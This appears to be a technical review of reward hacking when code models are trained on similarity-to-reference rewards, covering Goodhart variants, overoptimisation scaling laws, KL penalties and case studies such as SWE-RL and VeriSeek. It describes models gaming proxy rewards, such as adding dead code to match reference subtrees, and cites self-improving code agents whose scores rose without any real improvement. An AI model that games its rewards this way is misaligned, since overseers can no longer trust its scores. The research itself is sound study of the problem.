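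The theorem is too strict to help choose between rewards, because an incomplete test suite and a similarity score both count as hackable under it. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They also prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms closer to what developers can measure. Under its definition, a reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Most similarity scores are proxies by this definition, though often with a small r. Whether training on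 them leads to hacking depends on how the correlation changes as the policy moves away from the base policy.

### Four ways the correlation can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart effects into four kinds. All four can affect code similarity, sometimes in the same run.

**Regressional error** arises because selecting for a proxy also selects for whatever separates it from the goal. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so the highest-scoring outputs tend to be ones whose scores the noise raised. Of eight attempts at a task, the one closest to the reference may lead partly because it happened to name a variable `total`, as the human programmer did. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed and each supplies half the score's variance, then on average half of any lead in the score is real.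 This error makes optimisation less efficient but doesn't reverse it.

**Extremal.** Similarity may stop tracking correctness in the same way when scores are very high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond the data. Among a weak model's ordinary attempts, a similarity of 0.7 may well indicate a better grasp of the task than 0.3. Among programs above 0.98, most of the remaining differences are a few characters long and may be either harmless name changes or serious bugs.

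Resemblance and correctness can be correlated because they share a cause, in which case increasing resemblance directly does not make code more correct. A programmer who knows a project well tends to write patches that work and look like the project's other code, because that knowledge helps with both. A model trained with a similarity reward may learn the project's naming and layout without understanding the project any better.

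In the **adversarial** case, another agent responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the (possibly legendary) reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A policy trained on subtree recall could similarly fill its programs with unused code containing many common constructs, some of which would match subtrees of the reference.

These kinds of error need different remedies. Averaging over several references would reduce the effect of chance matches in variable names, but it would not stop a policy from adding dead code. Only simple regressional error is compatible with correctness rising for as long as similarity does, so if correctness starts to fall while similarity still rises, another kind of error is involved.

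### The rise and fall of the true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of such a fall, though for a chat-style model rather than for code. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in their place. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and checked the result with the gold one.

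The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- for choosing the best of n samples, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α measures the early gain and β measures the later loss. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = α/(2β) in the first case and d = exp(α/β − 1) in the second. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then held for 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

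Later work found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. There, correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. The best achievable gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that term by only 40%. Their theory also implies that the safe distance from the initial policy, measured as KL divergence,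 grows only with log M.

None of these curves comes from a similarity reward, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that Gao and colleagues' fitted constants do not carry over directly to coding work. Unlike a reward model, a similarity formula is not learned, so developers cannot improve it with more comparisons. However, the general shape of the curves does not depend on learned rewards. For *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues generated small artificial environments, each with a true reward and a series of imperfect proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so over-optimisation was common but far from inevitable. VeriSeek's results also declined at one point as training on its structural reward continued.

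In code, the clearest evidence that the problem grows with optimisation comes from agents that repeatedly revise a program to improve a measured score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) reports that the visible score improved without any improvement on held-out tasks in 26.4% of cases after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. Those scores came from running the code, so rewarding execution results instead of similarity does not by itself remove the effect.

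### What a KL penalty can do

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the correlation between similarity and correctness was measured. Its effect can be worked out exactly in an idealised case. For a given prompt and reference, the policy that maximises average similarity minus β times the KL divergence is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(S(y, y\*)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the initial policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Aouad and colleagues use this form as an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A weaker penalty, meaning a smaller β, shifts more probability to programs with high similarity. As 1/β increases, the share of correct programs changes at a rate equal to the covariance of S and V under the current policy. The share therefore rises only as long as the correct programs that the policy now writes are, on average, more similar to the reference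 than its wrong ones.

In another constructed example, a model answers a prompt in three ways. Clumsy, wrong programs make up 60% of its output and have a similarity of 0.2 to the reference. Correct programs in a style unlike the reference's make up 35% and have a similarity of 0.6. The remaining 5% closely imitate the reference but contain a bug, and their similarity is 0.9. The correlation between similarity and correctness is 0.74, well above the correlations that *ICE-Score* and *MATCH* report for BLEU and chrF.

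| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Average similarity | Share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.38 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 49% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 2% |

Training first replaces the clumsy programs, largely with correct ones. Once few clumsy programs are left, similarity can rise further only if the buggy imitations replace correct programs. Karwowski and colleagues describe the same change geometrically. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and optimisation moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest until it hits a face. It then has to move along the face, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

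The table omits the exact copy of the reference. Suppose the initial model writes it once in a million attempts. The copy would become more common than the buggy imitations only when β fell below about 0.009. As β fell further, the share of correct programs would approach 100%, so the argument from the maximum is true in the limit. But training can reinforce the copy only after the model happens to write it, and by then the policy has long been producing mostly wrong code.

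A well-chosen penalty would stop this model near the peak, but a penalty of 0.05 would not, and the similarity scores don't show which value is right. Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty gave no better trade-off than ending training sooner. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down, although they caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

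Theoretical results on KL penalties depend largely on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as true value plus error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are not very rare, a policy can behave almost exactly like the initial model but occasionally produce an output with a gigantic reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true value is no better than the initial model's. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar dependence on tails in a simple statistical model. The effect is weak when errors are normally distributed, but if the error's tail is heavier than the goal's, the highest scores can even correspond to lower true value.

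Similarity rewards avoid this failure because they are bounded. If no program can score above 1, an output that appears in 1% of attempts adds at most 0.01 to the average. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty permits good outcomes when errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, but similarity violates the second condition because the error, S − V, is never positive for a correct program and never negative for a wrong one. The table shows how much harm a bounded error can do.

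Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee without assuming independence. They replace KL with the chi-squared divergence χ², which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily. Measure the gains in proxy and true reward in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward can add at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² to the proxy gain, so a larger gain means the true reward has also risen. For a given χ², the largest possible proxy gain is √χ². With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward is guaranteed to improve once the proxy gain exceeds 44% of this maximum. With a correlation of 0.3, which is more typical of similarity scores, the threshold is 95%. In tests on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and language-model training, the chi-squared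 penalty often achieved a higher true reward than the KL penalty. But when the proxy is weak, the chi-squared penalty can guarantee improvement only for policies whose proxy gain is close to the maximum for their χ².

### When to stop

Early stopping aims to end training before further optimisation of the proxy starts to lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule that provably does this if developers know an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from the true reward (formally, the angle between the two when each is written as a vector). Training stops as soon as the proxy gains so little per unit of change in behaviour that some possible true reward within that limit might be falling. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but because it guards against the worst case, it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on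 the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed limit is too low.

For code, nobody knows that limit in advance, and estimating it requires an independent check of correctness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends measuring the relationship between proxy and quality again on the same reference set after optimisation, and treating it as a warning if the proxy score has risen but the relationship has weakened. A developer who cannot build environments for a million training tasks may well be able to build them for a few hundred. Running the model's programs on those tasks at intervals would show whether correct programs still resemble the reference more, on average, than incorrect ones. The developer could then keep the version of the model that passed the most tests.

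Stopping early can only recover the best version of the model that training has passed through. In the group with three copies of candidate A and one of candidate B, the first update already makes the only correct program less likely. If most groups are like this one, the best version is the model before training.

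## Training on the text of human patches

The best evidence for similarity rewards comes from SWE-RL, which Meta published in February 2025. SWE-RL computed its reward without running any code, yet the trained model fixed 41.0% of the real software bugs in a standard benchmark, the best result reported at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. How much the reward contributed depends on what else could have produced this result.

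### How SWE-RL trained its model

Wei and colleagues gathered the public activity on GitHub from January 2015 to August 2024 and copied 4.6 million repositories. This gave them 24 million merged pull requests, each with its discussion, the code before the change and the final patch. They dropped changes made by bots, empty or enormous changes, and changes that only updated version numbers, which left about 11 million. They also excluded every repository that the benchmark uses.

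The training problems came from pull requests in this pool that were linked to an issue (a written report of a problem) describing a bug. Each prompt contained the issue and the complete text of the files involved. In early experiments, the prompts included only the files the developers had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it saw. The researchers therefore added related files that the developers had not changed.

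The model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, reasoned about the issue and then wrote its changes as search-and-replace edits. An answer in the wrong format got a reward of −1. Any other answer got the difflib ratio between its patch and the merged patch, a number from 0 to 1. Training ran for 1,600 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems.

A patch lists the lines it deletes as well as the lines it adds, so this reward depends heavily on whether the model edits the right place. Suppose the merged patch replaces `return x < 0` with `return x > 0`. Replacing the same line with `return x == 0`, which is wrong, scores about 0.95, while replacing it with `return 0 < x`, which is correct, scores about 0.85. A correct fix in a different function would score far lower than either because it would share little text with the merged patch. In a large project, finding the faulty lines is much of the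 work, so a reward that mostly reflects location can still be useful.

### What the 41% measured

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in SWE-RL, consists of 500 issues from 12 Python projects. A patch counts as a solution if the project's tests pass once it is applied. The benchmark therefore measures behaviour rather than resemblance, so SWE-RL's result shows that training on resemblance improved the behaviour of the model's patches.

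However, the score measures the whole pipeline, which did run code. For each issue, the model wrote 500 patches, along with tests meant to reproduce the bug. The pipeline ran the patches against the 30 best tests and submitted only the highest-ranked patch. The score was 33.6% with 20 patches per issue and 40.0% with 160, and further patches added one more point. Wei and colleagues list the need for so many samples as a limitation, since it may be impractical for projects whose code takes a lot of compute to run.

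This was a strong result for early 2025. With Agentless, the pipeline that SWE-RL simplified, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8%. The other open models in the comparison were trained partly on outputs from one of these two commercial models, while SWE-RL used outputs from neither.

The number is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, scores about 60% on a leaderboard that gives models little more than a command line. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, labels it "Flawed" and estimates that 5–10% of its tasks are faulty. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review patches, and also reports that many that pass the benchmark's tests would not be good enough to merge.

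### Repair skill and formatting skill

Wei and colleagues took a cleaner measurement without the pipeline, giving each model the files that needed changing and taking one answer per issue. The repair rate rose from 5.4% before training to 34.8% after it, but the share of answers in the correct format also rose, from 12.2% to 95.6%. The last column below divides the repair rate by the share of answers in the correct format.

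| Model | Correct format | Issues repaired | Repaired, as a share of correctly formatted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, majority vote over 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% | 37% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

When the original model followed the format, it fixed the bug about as often as the trained model did, or more often. It probably followed the format mainly on easier issues, which would raise its ratio, so the table does not rule out a real gain in repair skill. But the jump from 5.4% to 34.8% does not measure that gain, because learning the format alone might account for most of the jump.

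The supervised model is the fairer comparison. It learned from the same pull requests, through worked solutions that Llama 3.3 wrote and the researchers filtered using the merged patches, mixed with general coding and conversation data. Its formatting was slightly better than SWE-RL's, but it repaired 26 fewer of the 500 issues, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 3 points, so SWE-RL's advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

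Even this comparison changes two things at once, because the supervised model was trained by a different method from SWE-RL and had no similarity reward. Isolating the effect of resemblance would take a second reinforcement-learning run that rewarded only the format. One of Wei and colleagues' ablations comes close, although that was not its purpose. They trained a variant with the same settings that got 1 for reproducing the merged patch exactly, 0 for any other valid patch and −1 for a bad format. Exact copies were so rare that the average reward was still about zero when training ended, and in practice the variant learned almost entirely from the format penalty.

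The variant ended with format accuracy similar to the main model's but repaired fewer issues, so graded similarity taught the model something about repair that formatting practice did not. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the graded score capturing partial correctness. The score may also, or instead, have taught the model to find the right lines, and the ablation cannot separate the two explanations.

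They also report gains outside bug fixing. On HumanEval+, a set of small programming tasks, the score rose from 76.2 to 79.9. On a test of predicting a program's output, it rose from 61.9 to 75.5, although the supervised model did almost as well (75.1). On competition mathematics, it rose from 63.2 to 73.7 under strict rules about how to present the answer, but only from 70.9 to 73.7 under lenient ones, so most of that gain again came from better formatting. Scores for using software libraries did not change. The supervised model's scores fell on several of these tests. Training on resemblance for 1,600 steps did no visible damage to the model's general abilities, which is evidence against the worst fears about over-optimisation, at least for a run of this length.

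Wei and colleagues acknowledge the reward's main weakness. Because it compares text rather than meaning, it may keep the model from exploring other fixes that work equally well. They did not measure how often this happened. Their plans for future work included letting the model run code.

### The argument from scale

*Nemotron-Cascade*, which Nvidia published in December 2025, argues for avoiding execution because it allows training on more problems. It says the burden of running many Docker containers had limited earlier reinforcement learning on software repair to about 10,000 distinct problems, and that a reward that needs no containers removes this limit.

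The supply of software tasks that come with a working environment was already growing. In the same month, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) listed four public collections, with 2,400, more than 8,000, more than 21,000 and about 50,000 tasks. Alibaba's collection of about 800,000 environments followed in 2026.

A similarity reward may also leave most of the extra data unused. SWE-RL trained for 1,600 steps of 32 problems each, so it used at most 51,200 problems. That is less than 0.5% of its pool and about the size of the largest collection on Wei, Sun and colleagues' list, which has 50,000 tasks. The large pool did offer more variety, since SWE-RL could draw on millions of repositories and the 50,000-task collection covers 128.

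Environments are no longer scarce, but running code in them still takes time and computing power. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every attempt by a coding agent needs its own copy of the software environment, which the trainer has to set up, prepare and later reset. Even self-contained contest programs take time to check. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the successor to Nvidia's project, tested 2,048 of them per training step, which took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores, or roughly 80 core-seconds per program.

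A similarity reward avoids the need to execute code, but it doesn't remove the other difficulties of reinforcement learning. *SERA* (2026), by a team of five, calls reinforcement learning difficult for a group of that size. Its reasons include sandboxed execution, generating attempts during training, coordinating them with updates to the model, and coping with unstable runs. A reward that doesn't execute code can still take a lot of compute. Nvidia's replacement for text matching used a model of 72 billion parameters to score attempts by models of 8 and 14 billion.

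### Text similarity against a model's judgment

Nvidia's reward has four cases:

- 1 if the patch matches the human one exactly;
- 0 if it leaves the original code unchanged, which would otherwise be an easy way to collect reward;
- −1 if the program that reads patches cannot parse it;
- in all other cases, the probability that Kimi-Dev-72B, a model specialised in software, answers "yes" when asked whether the two patches mean the same thing.

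Using the probability instead of the answer gives a graded score. A final stage of training with this reward raised three models' scores on SWE-bench Verified from 33.3% to 38.5%, from 31.6% to 37.2% and from 39.6% to 43.1%. The third model, with 14 billion parameters, slightly outscored DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on test results, which scored 42.2%. The two models had different starting points and used different tools in the evaluation, so the comparison doesn't show which reward is better, but it does show that a reward computed without running code could produce a competitive model in 2025.

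*Nemotron-Cascade* also includes the most careful comparison of text similarity with judged similarity. The researchers started from one intermediate model with 14 billion parameters and ran the same training under each reward, with and without a cut-off that set every score below 0.5 to zero. Each resulting model attempted every issue four times. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded, then the share of issues solved at least once.

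| Reward | Correct files supplied | Four files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% / 55.8% | 38.8% / 54.4% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% / 57.0% | 41.2% / 54.0% |
| Text similarity with cut-off | 42.8% / 58.0% | 41.6% / 55.2% |
| Judged similarity | 43.0% / 58.6% | 42.3% / 56.4% |
| Judged similarity with cut-off | 42.9% / 57.0% | 42.1% / 56.8% |

Every reward improved the average, by 0.9 to 1.3 points when the model was given the correct files and by 2.4 to 3.5 points when it had to pick the relevant files from four candidates. The larger gains in the second case suggest that much of what the model learned was where to make the change.

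*Nemotron-Cascade* concludes that text similarity is an unreliable guide below 0.5, because the cut-off helped the text reward but not the judged one. This is plausible, since two patches that share less than half their text may be different attempts at the same fix or may be unrelated, and small differences between such low scores are mostly accidental. But the evidence is thin, because the improvements of 0.2 and 0.4 points from the cut-off amount to about 4 and 8 more successful attempts out of 2,000 (500 issues with four attempts each).

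Judged similarity also beat plain text similarity by only 0.4 and 1.1 points, while changing only the maximum length of the training prompts in another ablation moved the averages by up to 1.3 points. When both rewards had the cut-off and the model had the correct files, the model solved more issues in four attempts when trained with text similarity than with judged similarity. If equivalent fixes in different words were the main problem, a judge that compares meaning should have guided training much better than a comparison of characters. Either such fixes were less common among the model's attempts than the objection implies, or the judge recognised them poorly.

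The cut-off doesn't help a correct patch that looks unlike the human one, because it sets the scores of all dissimilar patches to zero, whether they are correct or wrong.

### Combining text, trees and flow

SeCuRepair, by Yang and colleagues, trains a model for security repair, where usable environments are scarce. Its reward is the average of text, tree and flow scores that compare a patch with the human fix, or zero if the patch does not parse. The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on explanations and patches from a commercial model, keeping only the examples that resembled the human fix. They then trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts per prompt, starting with fixes in one or two places and moving on to fixes in many.

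Reinforcement learning raised the model's CodeBLEU score from 29.6 to 36.1 on one set of C and C++ vulnerabilities and from 25.9 to 31.3 on another, with no project in both the training and test data. The average reward levelled off at about 0.38 out of 1. Even after training, the model's patches were far from matching the references, so the guarantee that comes with a perfect score was of no practical use.

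To test the mixed reward, Yang and colleagues trained first with BLEU alone and then switched to the full reward, which improved CodeBLEU by a further 7.67% in relative terms. This is little evidence of correctness, because CodeBLEU also counts tree and data-flow matches, and the switch added both to the training reward. The second run also continued from where the first had stopped, so part of the improvement may come from the additional training. The researchers ran no tests on the patches, and they acknowledge both the static reward and the static metric as limitations.

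Their human evaluation is more informative. Four programmers with security experience rated 309 patches from each of three systems on a scale of 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the human fix in meaning. SeCuRepair scored at least 3, the threshold for a workable draft, on 58% of its patches, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Nearly all of that lead comes from patches rated exactly 3, which were incomplete or contained unneeded logic. SeCuRepair had 55 patches rated 4 or 5, and GPT-4o had 50. Such results may be good enough for a tool that proposes drafts to a human developer, which is the use Yang and colleagues intend.

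Some evidence suggests that the model relies less on surface wording than earlier systems. When the researchers replaced a variable's name in the input with a random string, the model's CodeBLEU score fell by 3.4%, against 14.8% for VulMaster, an earlier system trained by supervised fine-tuning. VulMaster differs from the model in too many ways for the comparison to show what the mixed reward contributed.

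### From similarity to execution

Meta's next project still used text similarity, but only to score patches that failed the hidden tests. *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that works on a repository through a command line for up to 128 turns. A patch gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the hidden tests. Otherwise, it gets 0 if its similarity to the human patch is above 0.5, and −1 if it is not. The developers kept similarity because early experiments suggested that it helped the model locate bugs, and because it provided a signal on issues that the model could not yet solve. They used a threshold instead of the raw score to avoid rewarding patches of low similarity.

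Under this scheme an unusual but correct patch gets the full reward, which removes the main objection to SWE-RL's reward. But training can still favor a wrong patch that resembles the reference. In a group with one passing patch, one failing patch that resembles the reference and two that do not, the rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25. The failing patch with a reward of 0 is above the mean, so training makes it more likely, though it reinforces the passing patch much more strongly.

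Code World Model's training included a second way to get a signal from hard issues. For problems that the model never solved, the prompt included the hidden test as a hint, which raised the success rate from 0% to about 30%. The hints were removed later in training. The training used 12,600 problems in all, close to the number that *Nemotron-Cascade* treats as a limit.

By December 2025, Wei, SWE-RL's first author, had dropped similarity from the reward. In a self-play method by Wei, Sun and colleagues, one model alternates between planting bugs in a working repository and repairing them. The original code could serve as a reference for every repair, but the reward depends only on the tests: +1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise. Scores rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. *SWE-growth* (2026) has since extended the method by using a stronger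 model as a teacher.

Other recent training also uses rewards from running code. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), also from Nvidia, still calls one of its stages "SWE-RL", but each attempt now runs in its own container and gets a pass/fail reward from the project's tests. Developers who want partial credit now tend to derive it from execution as well. *ExecCritic* (2026) gives 0.2 to a patch that passes a selected training test but fails the official suite, and *BoostAPR* (2026) trains its reward models on the share of tests that patches pass. Masud and colleagues found that execution rewards have remained the most common kind across the field, while rewards based on preferences or judges have grown fastest. None of these projects compared its reward with text similarity under equal conditions, so the shift toward execution is better evidence that it became practical than of how much better it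 works.

Rewards that don't require running code are now used mainly where no execution environment exists, and there a model's judgment has largely replaced text matching. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) trained a model to assess groups of patches together, accepting some noise in its verdicts in exchange for more data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* trains in two stages. In the first, a model with 120 billion parameters grades repairs to code that mostly has no container. This stage raised the average success rate from 41.9% to 44.3% in a fixed pipeline and from 49.8% to 50.8% when the trained model worked as an agent. The second stage uses test results as the reward.

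In the first of those stages, the developers excluded every prompt on which no attempt scored above 0.5, because such prompts made training less stable and less effective. A pass/fail reward would usually have given no signal on these prompts, and graded rewards were supposed to be most useful for them.

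## Training on the syntax tree, and comparisons with other rewards

### Adding structure to test results

Two years before SWE-RL, PPOCoder, the system from *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, already combined test results with resemblance to a reference. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. In PPO, a second network learns to predict the reward, and training makes an answer more likely if it does better than predicted. When the model finished a program, the trainer calculated

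test signal + AST match + data-flow match

and subtracted a KL penalty. The test signal was +1 for passing every unit test, −0.3 for failing one, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. The two match scores were those of CodeBLEU, each between 0 and 1.

Because the three terms have equal weight, resemblance can outweigh the tests. A failing program with match scores of 0.95 and 1.0 gets −0.3 + 1.95 = 1.65. A program that passes every test by a different approach, with match scores of 0.3 and 0.2, gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. *VeriReason* (2025), a later reward for circuit designs, avoids this by giving 2.0 to a design that passes its tests and at most 1.1 to one that only resembles the reference.

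Two of the three tasks in the PPOCoder experiments had no unit tests, so the test signal for them recorded only whether a program compiled. Among programs that compiled, the reward depended only on resemblance to the reference and the KL penalty. One of these tasks was to restore the last 25 tokens of a Python function. Training raised the share of completions that compiled from 52.1% to 97.7%, but exact matches with the original rose only from 42.61% to 42.63%, or one more function in a test set of 5,000. The PPOCoder paper takes the steady resemblance as a sign that the model had not resorted to arbitrary code that compiles easily. That is a fair reading, but the experiment does not show how many of the completions that compiled after training also behaved correctly.

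The third task, a set of programming problems called APPS, did have tests. PPOCoder raised the share of problems that a 770-million-parameter model solved in one attempt from 1.30% to 1.74%. CodeRL, an earlier method that trained the same model on test results without comparing structure, reached 1.71%. The two methods used different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the match scores, but it shows no benefit from them once tests were available. PPOCoder did clearly better on a second set of problems, solving 68.2% within 80 attempts against CodeRL's 63.0%. The PPOCoder paper credits that lead to PPO and the KL penalty, not to the match scores.

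An ablation on Java-to-Python translation tested the match scores more directly. The compiler signal alone helped a little, adding the tree match helped more than adding the data-flow match, and using everything together worked best. This supports the argument that rewarding resemblance can compensate for sparse feedback. However, the ablation measured how often the translations compiled. Python's compilation step checks little beyond syntax, so a translation can compile and still compute the wrong thing.

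### Training on tree similarity alone

VeriSeek, the Verilog model by Wang and colleagues, was trained with a reward that did not include test results. Testing a circuit requires a testbench, a program that feeds signals into a simulation of the design and checks the outputs. *Insights from Verification* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to VeriSeek, points out that public Verilog datasets rarely include testbenches.

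The researchers started from DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and continued its pre-training on Verilog and C/C++ code. They then trained it with PPO on the tree reward for ten passes over about 800 specifications, each paired with a reference design, from OpenCores, an open-source hardware community.

Tree matching suits Verilog because the order of a module's parallel blocks doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues show two equivalent modules, one with its four pieces in the order parity, flag, output and register, and the other in the order register, flag, parity and output. Comparing them in order would mismatch three of the four pieces. In an ablation, making the matching sensitive to order worsened the results. This is good evidence that the comparison should ignore differences that don't affect the circuit, but it doesn't show that the differences still counted are the ones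 that matter, since the algorithm also ignores constants and signal names.

The training data also suited a similarity reward, because the specifications were detailed enough to narrow down what the reference design could look like. They averaged about 2,760 tokens, more than three times the average of about 785 for the reference designs.

On VerilogEval, a benchmark that runs each design against a testbench, reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that passed from 58.4% to 61.6%, slightly above the 60.0% that the researchers report for GPT-4. The share of attempts that compiled rose much more.

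| VerilogEval, one attempt | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 76.3% | 85.1% |
| Worked | 58.4% | 61.6% |
| Worked, as a share of those that compiled | 77% | 72% |

For every hundred attempts, about nine more compiled but only about three more worked. The ratio in the last row may have fallen because the additional designs that compiled were for harder tasks, so it doesn't show that the model became worse at designing circuits. But it does suggest that the model mainly learned to write valid Verilog. The penalty of −5 for code that doesn't parse could have taught it this without any reference design. If the order-sensitive version kept the same penalties, its weaker results suggest that tree similarity also helped. A run with the penalties alone would show how much of the improvement came from tree similarity.

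The gain of 3.2 points is unlikely to come from chance variation in the sampled attempts. With 20 attempts at each of about 150 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be at most 1.3 points. That figure leaves out variation between training runs, so a second run might have produced a larger gain or none.

### An early decline and the choice of checkpoint

Wang and colleagues divide VeriSeek's reinforcement learning into four stages. Test performance peaked early in the first stage and declined from about step 50 to step 100 in the second. The last two stages led to "a well-tuned and stable policy", as they put it in an earlier version of the paper. They attribute the decline to a mismatch between the reward and the evaluation. If they are right, training was over-optimising tree similarity, which was still rising or holding steady while fewer circuits worked.

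The decline may be a case of over-optimisation, but the evidence doesn't establish this, and the timing gives some reason for doubt. With about 800 problems and batches of eight, one pass over the data takes about 100 steps. If the researchers counted steps this way, the decline began after about 400 scored attempts, halfway through the first pass. SWE-RL's model went through about 819,000 scored attempts without visible damage to its general abilities. PPO can also be unstable early in training regardless of the reward's quality, because the network that predicts rewards is still inaccurate and its errors distort the updates. The benchmark behind the curve, RTLLM2.0, has only 50 designs, so a change in the results for one design moves the pass rate by up to two points.

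Because pass rates on RTLLM2.0 rise, fall and then settle during training, the reported results depend on which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) the researchers used. The paper gives no rule for choosing it, and RTLLM2.0 is also one of the two benchmarks on which they compare VeriSeek with other models. The public model card, *Veriseek* (WANGNingroci, 2024), calls the released weights the "best model weight", and the earlier version of the paper plots the best and the converged PPO models separately. This evidence is consistent with the researchers having chosen the checkpoint by its RTLLM2.0 score, but it doesn't prove that they did.

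Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test benchmark inflates that score, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The VerilogEval result would be inflated less, because luck on one benchmark doesn't carry over to different tasks.

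The earlier version of the paper also predicts that, with longer training, reinforcement learning would eventually bring the model to the state that supervised fine-tuning would have reached, because the reward comes from the same reference code that fine-tuning would use. It treats that state as inferior, so the gain would be temporary and would depend on stopping training at the right time.

Developers still need to choose when to stop training, even if the reward includes functional correctness. *QiMeng-CRUX* (2025) trained a Verilog model with GRPO on a mixture of format, compilation and functional rewards, and evaluated a checkpoint every ten steps. The share of tasks solved in one attempt rose until about step 460 and then dropped slightly. This step number is not comparable with the one from the other run, which used a different algorithm and different data.

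### Tree, text, data flow and testbench on the same model

Wang and colleagues, who developed VeriSeek, soon switched to a reward based on tests. In their 2025 follow-up, they write that the tree reward does not ensure functional correctness, and they compare it with three alternatives: data-flow similarity, BLEU and the share of test cases passed. For the tests, they had GPT-4o write testbenches for 6,704 designs and kept only the testbenches that the original design passed. They then trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5-Coder family with each of the four rewards.

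In the PPO runs, each signal served directly as the reward. In the others, the signal determined which of two generated designs was better, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model to make the better design more likely and the other less likely. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt and the second is the percentage solved within ten.

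| Training | RTLLM v2 | VerilogEval v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.8 / 66.1 | 47.8 / 69.1 |
| PPO, tree similarity | 47.5 / 61.2 | 47.0 / 63.1 |
| PPO, data-flow similarity | 48.4 / 61.9 | 45.5 / 62.7 |
| PPO, BLEU | 48.0 / 63.2 | 46.2 / 61.4 |
| PPO, testbench | 49.3 / 62.1 | 45.4 / 62.1 |
| DPO, tree similarity | 49.2 / 63.1 | 48.7 / 66.1 |
| DPO, data-flow similarity | 51.5 / 66.3 | 48.1 / 66.1 |
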